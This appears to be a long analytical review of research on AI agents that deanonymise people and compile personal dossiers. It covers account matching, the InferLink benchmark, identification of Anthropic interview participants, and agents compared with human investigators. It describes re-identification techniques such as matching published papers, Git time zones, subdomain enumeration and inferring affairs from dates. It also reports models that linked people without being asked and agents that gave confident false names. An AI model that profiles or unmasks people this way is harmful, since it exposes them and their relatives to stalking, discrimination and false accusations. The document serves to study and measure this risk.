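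A tournament needs many proposed matches to compare, so it suits someone who wants to link thousands of accounts but is no use to a stalker looking for one, who would have to rely on a model's own confidence. That may not be a handicap. When Lermen and colleagues tried a tournament on the film fans, recall at 90% precision was 3.6%, compared with 8.7% for the confidence scores, although the model that produced those scores was much stronger than the one that judged the tournament.

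A correct match in this experiment shows only that two accounts have the same owner, which becomes dangerous when one of them is already tied to a name. The users had also written at least 100 comments in each part. Quietheron's four or five informative posts would give the attack much less material.

### Larger pools and missing partners

A real site can have far more members than any of these pools. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. With search alone, it fell faster, from 47.6% to 26.6%. With reasoning, recall fell by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. A similar extrapolation from the Reddit results gives about 35% with a million.

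They describe the Reddit estimate as coarse and ask readers to allow large margins of error. The line is based on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000, so a pool of a million is a hundred times larger than any in the data. The decline may also steepen, as it did in the illustration from Rocher and colleagues. The LinkedIn results stay close to a straight line from ten candidates to 89,000, which is some reason to expect a slower decline here, at least up to a million.

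Lermen and colleagues also studied what happens when most accounts have no match. They added 5,000 Reddit histories that had no match in the pool, then used their precision formula to calculate how the attack would perform if matches were rarer. When only one account in 10,000 has a match, they calculate that search with reasoning still has a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision. They conclude that the attack would probably still find some of the few people who can be identified.

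This conclusion depends on an error rate that the experiment was too small to measure. If one account in 10,000 has a partner and recall is 9%, then to reach 90% precision the attacker can falsely match no more than about one in a million accounts that have no partner. The experiment had 5,000 such accounts, so the calculation can reach 90% only if the threshold is high enough that none of them is falsely matched and the error rate is then treated as zero. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 would still contain no false matches about 60% of the time, but the real precision would be about 8%.

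In explaining why they left the tournament out of this analysis, Lermen and colleagues warn that estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare. The 9% is best read as evidence that some matches are so distinctive that none of 5,000 unrelated accounts produced one as convincing. It doesn't show that someone could search a whole platform and trust the results.

### Agents repeat the Netflix attack

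In all three experiments, researchers designed the pipeline and chose the model for each stage. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether an agent could work out a method for itself. They used the Netflix data and drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers. For each target, they took two to eight of the subscriber's ratings, changed about half of them by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent received these altered ratings, the full pool and general instructions in plain language to compare films, ratings and dates. It could read files and run code but could not access the web.

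The table gives the share of targets whose record each method found. The range for the classical method covers two versions, one that tolerates date errors of up to 14 days and one that tolerates up to 21.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

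With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as a method that took two specialists to devise. This supports the claim that agents lower the skill an attacker needs. They can do that without outperforming the old program, as long as they work well enough without anyone having to write one.

The results for two ratings are harder to interpret. Ko and colleagues compare GPT-5's 79.2% with the classical method's 56.0% in their summary. The version of the classical method that reached 60.2% is a fairer comparison, because it tolerates date errors as large as the ones they introduced. Claude's 53.3% has a margin of 19 points either way, so its rate could be well above or below the classical method's.

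GPT-5 may also lead partly because it guesses more readily. The classical method names nobody when the two best records score about the same, but here the target was always in the pool, and Ko and colleagues counted an abstention as a failure. In some of the unsuccessful runs, they found that Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 more consistently used weak clues to choose between them. In a pool that might not contain the target, some of those choices would name the wrong person. Ko and colleagues report how many targets each method found, but not its precision.

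The pool was also much smaller than the original. Singling out one subscriber among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with 19 in the full data.

### Linking people during ordinary analysis

In the experiments so far, the user asked for a match. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to test whether agents also identify people when the user has asked for something else. Each test has two invented tables, such as a shop's customer records and an anonymous log of product reviews. Each table has ten rows, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns. Three are broad, such as product type, and two contain details distinctive enough to identify the person, such as an unusual number of refunds.

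The clues come in three kinds: personal traits and habits, places and times, and a mixture of both. Ko and colleagues made 20 pairs of tables for each kind and used every pair with three different requests, for a total of 180 cases. In the shop example, the user might ask whether people who write more reviews also spend more. To request a link, the user asks whether any customer appears in both tables. In the most targeted request, the user suspects a particular customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings and asks the agent to find that customer's entries.

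The figures below are averages over the three kinds of clue, so each comes from 60 cases. The agents had no special instructions about privacy.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The 48% for o4-mini may really be 52%, since Ko and colleagues give two different figures for one of its components.

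Claude 4.5 identified the person in 46 of the 60 cases in which nobody asked it to. A company that gives an agent two tables for a sales report could therefore unintentionally get a report that links a named person to their anonymous reviews, and an employee could learn who wrote them just by reading it.

GPT-5 linked people in only 8 of the 60 cases and still completed 87% of the tasks, while Claude completed 97%. Most of the analysis was evidently possible without identifying anyone, which counts against the objection that the benchmark makes linking almost unavoidable. The objection arises because Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that need both tables, and the most obvious way to learn whether reviewers spend more is to match reviewers to customers. However, the completion score didn't measure the quality of the work, so an analysis that avoided linking may have been worse in ways the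 benchmark missed.

The models seldom refused when users asked for a link. The main exception was GPT-5, which declined a quarter of the requests to find a particular person from places and times. It succeeded on 65% of those requests, compared with 90% when the user gave the same kind of clues but named no one. Ko and colleagues suspect that safety training leads models to treat a name combined with locations and times as surveillance, but a name combined with shopping habits as routine business. Most of o4-mini's failures were wrong or missed matches rather than refusals.

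InferLink is better evidence of whether models will link people than of how well they can. In a table of ten rows, an agent picking at random would find a particular person one time in ten. A real customer file has thousands of rows, and several customers may share the same unusual number of refunds. Ko and colleagues acknowledge leaving such near-duplicates for later work.

### The people in the datasets

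The 987 people in the LinkedIn experiment had all chosen to link their accounts publicly. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people may reveal more in their posts than someone who depends on a pseudonym, even after a model has removed names and links. A reader commenting on their online summary pointed out that the people whose accounts were split weren't trying to stay anonymous either. A whistleblower who never mentions an employer would presumably be harder to match than a programmer who lists three. The experiments can't show how much harder, because a dataset of known pairs doesn't include people who successfully keep their accounts separate.

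Splitting an account creates a different bias, because both parts come from someone who was using a single name and had no reason to behave differently in each. People often open a second account to discuss something they keep out of the first, such as an illness or a divorce. Lermen and colleagues note that behaviour may differ more between separate platforms than between two communities or two periods on the same site. The datasets' entry requirements bias the results in the same direction, since the film fans had to mention the same film twice and the Reddit users had to write at least 200 comments.

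Some features of the design make the attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. A real attacker could combine somebody's taste in films with everything else in their posts and search the web for confirmation. Real users also sometimes leave in the kind of detail that Lermen and colleagues took out, such as the name of a project they founded. The biases probably don't cancel. The measured recall could be too low for a talkative user who takes few precautions, and it is almost certainly too high for a careful one.

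### Newer models and what they remember

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and neither group appears to have repeated its tests with newer ones. The December 2026 study by Paleka and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, profiles named volunteers instead of matching accounts. Lermen and colleagues' pipeline focuses on what people say and mostly ignores their writing style, which some related work covers. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that gathers candidate authors and compares them with the help of measured features of their style.

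*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. It tested whether models could identify the known author of a single text without a list of candidates, web access or other samples of the author's writing. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. When it stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

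These results depend on the model having been trained on the person's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it described as very familiar, but none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. It also failed to identify any Reddit account that had not been active in the same community before. The method works best on people who have published a lot, and it would probably fail on Marta.

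Memory of this kind makes the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Reddit and Hacker News, so a model might match two halves of an account partly because it has already seen them together. They argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, because their results improved when the models put more effort into reasoning. But Desai and colleagues found that extra effort also helps a model remember, which weakens that argument. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, maximum effort raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

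The pipeline's design limits how much the model's memory of its training data could have contributed. With the Reddit histories, the model that chose the match saw only lists of traits, such as a city, a profession and a few hobbies, not the comments. In the LinkedIn experiment, it would have had to remember which Hacker News account belonged to a named person, even though another model had removed the username and links. Lermen and colleagues also point out that an attacker doesn't care whether a correct match comes from memory or reasoning. But memory could help only with sites whose posts were in the training data, and those of small members-only forums probably weren't.

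## Agents that search the open web for a name

In the matching experiments, the attacker always had a list of candidates. Someone who comes across quietheron's posts has no such list. Anyone who has left a trace on the web is a candidate, and the attacker has to find a name and decide whether it is the right one. Researchers have tested agents on this task using forum accounts, interviews, search histories and chat logs. In several of the studies, nobody could be certain whether the agent was right.

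### Hacker News and Reddit users

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to a LinkedIn page. They again chose people who had connected their accounts to their real names, which let them check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and left out direct identifiers, much as in the matching experiment. The agent then searched the web for the person who fitted the summary.

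They ran the same test on two small groups of Reddit users. One group was academics whose usernames revealed their real names. The other was people who had posted their LinkedIn page on a forum about software careers to get feedback on their résumés.

| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
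| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337, one short of the total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each search cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name, excluding the cost of checking which names are correct. Lermen and colleagues think recall was low on the career forum because many of its users discussed ordinary software topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

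As with the matching experiments, recall would probably be lower for people who try to hide. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to average people, because an attacker who judges confidence well has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often. Their results support this only weakly. The agent named the wrong person for 3% of the career group, 7% of the Hacker News users and 20% of the academics, but the Reddit groups are too small for the differences to mean much.

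The agent's precision would fall if it correctly identified fewer people, even if its rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. If it still named the wrong person for 7% of a more careful group but correctly identified only 10% of them, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked people how they use AI at work. Scientists gave 125 of the interviews. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the participants hadn't published their names alongside their answers, so these transcripts are closer to what a real attacker would face. Several teams have since tried to identify the participants.

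In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) started with the scientists. A language model picked out the 24 transcripts that discussed published work, and an agent then searched for each publication. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. In the seventh, the scientist's main project was probably still under review, and the agent had found earlier papers by some of the same authors.

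Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. It gave names for 11 and declined or failed to name the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted something in the person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues also tried to identify the scientists from their transcripts and confirmed six identities.

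The three counts can't be added together because they may include some of the same scientists. Ko and colleagues note that they can't tell whether their six are the same as Li's, because Li didn't disclose any names. If every accepted match is right, the three teams found between nine and 21 different scientists. Li's 25% success rate and the 27% that Lermen and colleagues achieved are shares of transcripts already selected for mentioning research. As shares of all 125 scientists, the rates are 5% and 7%.

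Li's six cases are recovered publications, and not all of them identify one person. Some are theses with a single author, but a paper with several authors identifies only a small group. Whether researchers count such groups affects the totals. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 participants and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), from the same laboratory, counts 53 identifiable transcripts in the same dataset, but it includes cases in which the agent found only a small set of people, such as a paper's authors.

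Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make the consent clearer, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Li quotes the interview script for the general workforce, which included an assurance to participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

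### Why published research gives scientists away

The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. A reply might mention an unusual method, a narrow research question, the equipment and the size of the team. Few projects share all of these details, even though none of them is a name. A journal then publishes an abstract that describes the same project in similar technical language, with the authors' names above it. Quietheron was identifiable because a race organiser had published the results, and journals publish similar named records for nearly every scientist.

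Identifying the paper usually narrows the search to a handful of authors, and the transcript often contains hints about which one is speaking. For example, a speaker who ran the experiments and worries about a supervisor's opinion is probably not the supervisor. In one of Ko and colleagues' cases, the agent found a statement of research philosophy on a scientist's public profile that nearly matched one in the transcript.

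Because nobody could confirm their 43 matches, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews for which they knew the right answer. They based these on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and they hid that forum's pages from the agents. On average across the models, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors in this set but only 6% of the actors. When the agents were confident, they were right 90% of the time about professors and 48% of the time about actors.

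Wen and Li explain that a professor's institution, field and publications appear in public indexes and together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Some of the gap may also come from the interviews, which asked about using AI at work. The generated answers included a quarter of the known facts about the average actor, compared with 44% for journalists.

For scientists, the risk also grows after the transcript comes out because, as Li points out, an unpublished project becomes searchable once its paper appears. This would probably happen in the seventh case.

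### How an agent narrows the field

The agent has no list of candidates, so it has to make one. It builds a rough profile from the text, such as a profession, a region and some interests, and searches for people who fit the most distinctive part. It then uses the remaining details to rule people out. For quietheron, the race would be a better place to start than the greenhouse, because a search for people with greenhouses would return far too many.

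Ko and colleagues describe these stages in a test on masked ChatGPT conversations. The logs came from their own research group and contained 1,916 sessions by at most 12 people. A model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, then masked the names, e-mail addresses and file paths in them. An agent with web search received all 30 together. It used hints about location and affiliation to identify a broad set of people. It narrowed this set to a particular group or field using the writer's role and research topic, and then to a few candidates using clues about publications. Finally, it compared the timing of events mentioned in the chats with the candidates' public career histories, and only one person fitted.

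That was the only person it identified. Most of the other conversations had only enough detail to place the person in a broad group. The successful identification depended on details that had built up over many turns, partly because chatbots ask follow-up questions and people answer them.

An agent can also identify people from their search histories, without any conversation. In August 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries by some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. Ko and colleagues gave 40 of these histories to an agent that could search the web. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources, nearly 20 years after the searches.

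Some of the ten had searched for things connected with a business, and the agent matched those searches to public registries. Others had searched for an institution or profession as well as distinctive local interests, or for an unusual project title or competition that appeared elsewhere on the web. Identifying the person also links their name to the rest of their search history, which may include searches about an illness, a lawsuit or debts.

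The rate of 10 out of 40 doesn't apply to AOL users as a whole, because Ko and colleagues chose long histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests. But they also excluded some of the easiest cases, in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in their résumés.

In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, the agents had much more trouble finding a page about the person than recognising them. Even the most successful agent got the right name into its search results for only 53% of the interviews. Once the right name appeared in a result, the agents gave it as an answer 91% of the time.

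Longer searches didn't necessarily help. The five most accurate agents found between 47% and 48.3% of the people, although the slowest of them took about six times as long as the fastest. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any name in it was right, and some models gave several names.

### Checking a name that nobody will confirm

Anthropic may be able to check the matches from its interviews. The participants certainly could, but researchers can hardly ask a suspected participant without revealing that they have linked the person to a transcript. Li sent Anthropic a few examples to verify, but the reply Li describes was about consent, not whether the names were right. Without confirmation, the teams had to decide what evidence was enough.

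Li, Lermen and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues all compared the text with public records by hand. This catches contradictions, such as the two that Lermen and colleagues noticed, but it is less likely to catch a wrong name when that person closely resembles the right one. A colleague who worked on the same project at the same university in the same years would match almost everything in the transcript, and the person checking sees mainly the evidence that led the agent to that name.

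In Wen and Li's first pass over the 1,250 transcripts, the agent reported high confidence in 124 answers, but 60 of these pointed to the Anthropic dataset itself and three to a business or organisation. They retried those 60, which brought the number of transcripts with a named individual to 72. They then searched for each of these people up to four times and kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three runs. This left 42 matches, and a separate method added one more.

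About four in ten of the names therefore did not hold up when the search was repeated a few times, even though the agent had been confident in most of them. A single run is poor evidence. Repeating the search removes names that come up by chance, but it doesn't catch a mistake the agent makes every time. For example, the agent might repeatedly name a senior researcher with a prominent web page instead of the student who gave the interview.

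The ChatGPT case had a better check, since Ko and colleagues knew who belonged to the group, and the agent named one of its members. But they didn't know which member had written which session. If the clues had already led the agent to the group's web page, any name it took from there would probably have been a member's.

Because of these limits, the counts could be too high, since some accepted matches may be wrong, or too low, since the researchers may have rejected correct ones for lack of evidence. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that neither their figure nor Li's can be fully verified.

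### Names the model already knew

An agent with web access may get a name from its training data rather than from a search. Wen and Li tested this by running four models on the artificial interviews with search turned off. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, whose weights are public, correctly named between 15% and 28% of the people. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%.

With search turned on, Wen and Li recorded whether a model typed the person's name into a query before the name had appeared in any result. Kimi K3 did this and then answered correctly in 22% of all the interviews. In another 19%, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li reran both sets without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% of the first set right, but only 25% of the second. It had mostly used the web to confirm a guess in the first set and to discover a name in the second. For the two Gemini models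 and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, discovery was three to five times as common as confirmation.

People who have publicly answered questions on Reddit are more likely than most to appear in training data. Nearly half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, professors or actors, and another 101 ran or had founded companies. Blocking the agent's web access would remove only part of the risk for people like them.

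The Hacker News test doesn't allow this separation, so some of its 226 correct names may also have come from memory. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish the agent's contribution from the search engine's.

### Confident wrong names

An attacker who can't verify a name will probably rely on the agent's stated confidence, and this often works. Wen and Li found that in the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% of the names the models offered were correct. Among names the models marked as high or very high confidence, between 89% and 97% were correct.

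But the same confidence label can correspond to very different levels of accuracy. When Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its confidence in a name as high, the name was correct 44% of the time, compared with 97% when it marked its confidence as very high. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, about 99% of the names marked very high were correct when it could search, but only 55% were when it couldn't. Wen and Li could measure this because they knew the correct names. Someone using an agent on a real account couldn't tell whether its confidence labels were reliable without first testing it on people whose identities they knew.

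The agents sometimes saw the right name but chose another. In these cases, 82% of the answers named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. Precision would probably be lower for real authors, because all 822 people had a web page for the agent to find.

### Court decisions and people with little online

The clearest negative result comes from *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), which tested whether language models could identify people in 7,673 anonymized rulings from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court, which knew the real names, helped check the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified a single person. GPT-4 received only the 50 rulings that had drawn the most plausible guesses from other models, and it gave no names. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal for the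 time being in the vast majority of cases.

None of these models could search the web, so the experiment mainly tested what they remembered. A second test suggests how much the lack of search mattered. Nyffenegger and colleagues took seven rulings they had linked to press coverage by hand and gave GPT-4 the most relevant passages from about 2,000 news articles. It identified five of the seven defendants, but the scoring accepted partial names and the model gave only one full name. People had already done the hard part of finding the right articles, which an agent would have to do itself.

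No later study appears to have repeated the Swiss experiment with an agent that can search the web. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the Swiss results as evidence that the current risk is low for well-anonymized cases. That conclusion is out of date for AI agents because it rests on models from 2023 without web access.

Experiments with human investigators suggest that some rulings would still be difficult to deanonymise. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a test in which six people tried to identify those involved in ten verdicts from German district courts. They had up to 35 minutes for each verdict, and the researchers had chosen verdicts with many risky details. The six worked out an insurance company from the format of a case reference and a city from its table of average rents, but they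 didn't identify any private individuals. They also made many false matches, including one based on press reports of a similar accident exactly a month away from the right date.

Results were different for higher courts, which hear more prominent cases. In a 2023 experiment that Evert also summarises, 54 law students tried to identify the people, companies and authorities in 50 published German decisions and uncovered some of the names. Evert's own project tested 17 prominent cases after thorough anonymization, and the few successful attacks relied mostly on press coverage. A newspaper report can identify a defendant, as a journal article can identify a scientist, by describing the same events next to a name, but most people in district court cases never receive press coverage.

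A recent American case involved a much more visible person. A federal appeals court had published reports on a judge's misconduct without giving the judge's name, sex or district. The legal news site Above the Law reported in *Judiciary Tried To Hide 'Sex In Chambers' Judge's Name* that it gave the reports to two AI models with web search, and both named the same judge. *A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026) quotes the site's account of how the models did this in about ten minutes. The reports' term for local prosecutors ruled out one state. The penalty implied that the judge was neither the current chief judge nor semi-retired, and the clerks' employment dates excluded recent appointments. A remark about a former colleague then pointed to a particular prosecutor's office.

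The models had a small pool to search, since the court oversees judges in only three states and their careers are public. *Judicial Whodunit* (Turley, 2026) reported in late May that a law professor had pointed to one judge from the same clues, while admitting that this wasn't conclusive proof. If that analysis was online when the models ran, they could have found the name there, and their agreement would add little to the professor's guess.

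## Agents compared with human investigators, and judged by the people profiled

Lermen and colleagues said their agent matched work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. Paleka and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by giving three professional investigators and an agent the same questions about the same people. In a second experiment, their agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and the researchers asked the volunteers to judge them. Everyone investigated had agreed to take part and could say whether an answer was right, a check that the teams working on the Anthropic interviews didn't have.

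### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

The first experiment used seven volunteers and 88 questions about their families, romantic relationships, homes and other personal details. According to Antipov, the investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. The agent could also consult commercial databases, but not closed government or company systems.

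The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and answered 78% correctly with an average budget of $70. It also correctly answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators got right. The number of questions that only an investigator answered would be just as informative, because it would show how much a client gains by using both.

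The agent's later correct answers cost much more than its early ones. There were 12 or 13 questions per volunteer, so if each investigation covered one volunteer, the investigators' correct answers cost about $41 each. The agent's first seven or so cost about $2.30 each, and another $54 produced roughly three more, at about $19 each. The 18-fold saving therefore applies to the questions the agent could answer most cheaply. At the higher budget, the agent cost a quarter as much as an investigator and did better, but the investigators stopped after about four hours, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have charged to reach 78%.

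### How far the comparison holds

The result covers only desk research, and the rules favoured the agent. Antipov reports that the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that exist only offline, and that Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this. A neighbour, for example, might have quickly settled a question about someone's family. Private investigators also do a lot of work that no online agent can do, such as watching whether a man who claims to have a bad back plays tennis.

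The investigators, however, were allowed to use any AI tools they chose, and might have scored lower than 55% without them. The experiment therefore compares an agent working alone with a professional using AI. This is probably the more useful comparison by now, since few clients would hire an investigator who refused to use AI.

The two prices also cover different things. Four hours at $72 comes to $288, so the investigators' $284 must be almost entirely pay for their time, which presumably included checking what they found. The agent's $16 appears to cover only the cost of running it. If a client paid a professional for half an hour to check the agent's answers, the total would rise to $52, and the saving would fall from 18-fold to between five- and sixfold. That's still a large saving, but only someone who doesn't care whether the answers are right can skip the check and pay $16.

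Seven people is a small sample, and asking a dozen questions about each of them doesn't make it much larger. A person with a rare surname and a talkative family is easy to research on nearly every point, so the questions about that person tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of questions, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 88 questions, 12.6 per person and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 27. The margin of error on a score of 55% would then be about 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for 88 unrelated questions.

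The gap between the agent and the investigators is more reliable than either score, because both sides researched the same seven people, and a volunteer who was easy to research raised both scores. Another seven volunteers would be unlikely to reverse the result. The exact ratio of 18 is less certain because it also depends on the skill and fees of only three investigators, and a different three might easily have made it 10 or 30.

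### Dossiers judged by their subjects

In the second experiment, the agent wrote open-ended dossiers instead of answering set questions. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Of the roughly 140 volunteers, 89 read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire.

The volunteers rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to compile something comparable was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

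The two press accounts differ on one result. Antipov writes that about 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover, while 爱范儿 writes that 80% were shocked by at least one finding. People can be shocked by a fact that took one search to find, for instance if they had forgotten that a school newsletter was still online. The 爱范儿 version would therefore be weaker evidence of the agent's skill than Antipov's, but stronger evidence of how little people know about their own exposure.

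The volunteers' estimate of 30 hours is weaker evidence than the contest with the investigators. The volunteers knew their own lives well, but most had presumably never tried to investigate anyone. Someone who has never heard of an address database may expect a search to take days when a professional would need a minute. 爱范儿 multiplies the 30 hours by the investigators' fees to get about $2,200 per dossier, which would make the agent 22 times cheaper. This is similar to the 18-fold saving from the first experiment, but it relies on the volunteers' guess about the hours.

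About 50 volunteers didn't complete the questionnaire, and they may have felt differently from those who did. Among those who completed it, 24 people (27%) saw a risk of serious harm. The share in the whole group would be 17% if none of the missing volunteers agreed with them, and 54% if all of them did. The true figure would be nearer the lower end if the missing volunteers gave up because they found nothing of interest in their dossiers, and nearer the upper end if they were too upset to continue.

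The volunteers had also chosen to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. A person with a serious secret has good reason not to volunteer, so the experiment may understate the harm dossiers could do. But people who volunteer for a study of AI agents may be unusually active online. At least some of them evidently wrote software or published academic papers, and the earlier experiments found that such people are easier to identify than most. An 80-year-old with no social media accounts would probably have a much shorter dossier, unless relatives had posted photographs of them.

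### Facts that nobody had published

Some of the most personal findings didn't appear in any source. The agent worked out the dates of one volunteer's past relationship and the start of the current one, and found that the two relationships overlapped. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer confirmed the affair and had believed it was well hidden.

An invented case shows how this kind of inference works. A woman posts a holiday photograph of herself and her boyfriend in June. Years later, his wedding website says that he and the bride got together in April of the year the photograph was posted. Neither page mentions the other woman, and neither is embarrassing by itself. A reader can learn only by comparing the dates that the two relationships overlapped from April until at least June, a fact that could end the marriage.

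The same reasoning easily goes wrong. If the photograph was from the previous summer and the woman posted it late, there was no affair. The agent would need another source for the date of the holiday, and even then the couple might have misremembered April. A volunteer can correct this sort of mistake at once, but a suspicious spouse who receives the dossier can't, and an innocent person's denial sounds much like a guilty person's.

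The agent also estimated people's time zones from Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code. Git stores each change with the author's local time and its offset from universal time. One entry narrows the author's location to a broad strip of the world. A few years of entries can show when someone moved abroad or took a long trip, though a trip will not appear if the laptop stayed on home time.

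The agent also tried many possible subdomains, the names that can come before a website's main address. This is a small-scale form of enumeration, and it can turn up pages that the owner put online without linking to them. Such a page is obscure in Hartzog and Stutzman's sense because search engines don't show it. That protection disappears once someone tries enough names, which an agent can do without getting bored.

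Relatives and acquaintances were another source. One dossier revealed a family connection to a senior military officer that the volunteer hadn't publicised, another mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a third said that a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. The volunteers had consented to the research, but it is hard to see how the relative in the institution could have. Any study of this kind will have the same problem, because investigators look for information about a person's family, and for the same reason the 140 dossiers exposed considerably more than 140 people.

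According to the abstract, the agent "occasionally" recovers evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. The examples show that it can make these discoveries, and they are more convincing than the unverified names from the Anthropic interviews because the volunteers confirmed them. But they are the most striking cases from a large set, and an agent is unlikely to find evidence of an affair when it profiles a randomly chosen person, even if that person has had one.

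### Errors among thousands of true words

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. That sounds inconsistent with a score of 8.2 out of 10, but a long document can be mostly right and still almost certainly contain an error. Antipov reports a closer analysis of the material on 20 volunteers, in which about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. If errors were independent, the probability that a dossier with n claims contained at least one false one would be

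1 − 0.97ⁿ

A dossier with 100 claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one false one. A 12,800-word dossier probably contains several hundred claims. With 300, an average of nine would be false, and a dossier without any false claims would be extremely rare.

The 3% is an average over easy and difficult claims, so it doesn't show how far to trust the surprising ones. Suppose 290 of the 300 claims are facts such as the volunteer's employer, degree and home town, copied from a public profile, and the other 10 are inferences about relationships, health or money. If all nine errors were among the inferences, the dossier would still be 97% accurate, but nine of its ten most sensitive claims would be false. The real errors can't be that concentrated, since the volunteers confirmed many of the surprising findings. But an inference from two holiday photographs is probably less reliable than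 a job title on a company website. A separate error rate for inferred claims would be far more useful to anyone deciding what to do with a dossier.

Some errors were funny, like the cat's Facebook page, but one dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements. The volunteer said such an accusation could destroy someone's career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements in the assessment were rated as capable of significant harm. At that rate, the hypothetical dossier with nine false claims would contain slightly more than one harmful falsehood on average.

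The true claims in a profile make the false ones more dangerous. A recruiter who recognises the employer, the university and the photographs has good reason to believe the rest, which may include a false accusation that the candidate exaggerated their achievements. The same accusation would be easier to doubt if it appeared anonymously and on its own. The candidate is unlikely to learn why they were rejected, so nobody corrects the mistake.

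The $100 price of a dossier also excludes the time needed to check it. Reading its 12,800 words at 240 words a minute takes 53 minutes, which would cost $64 at the investigators' hourly fee. Checking the sources as well would bring the total to well over $164. A client who skipped these checks would be left with several false claims.

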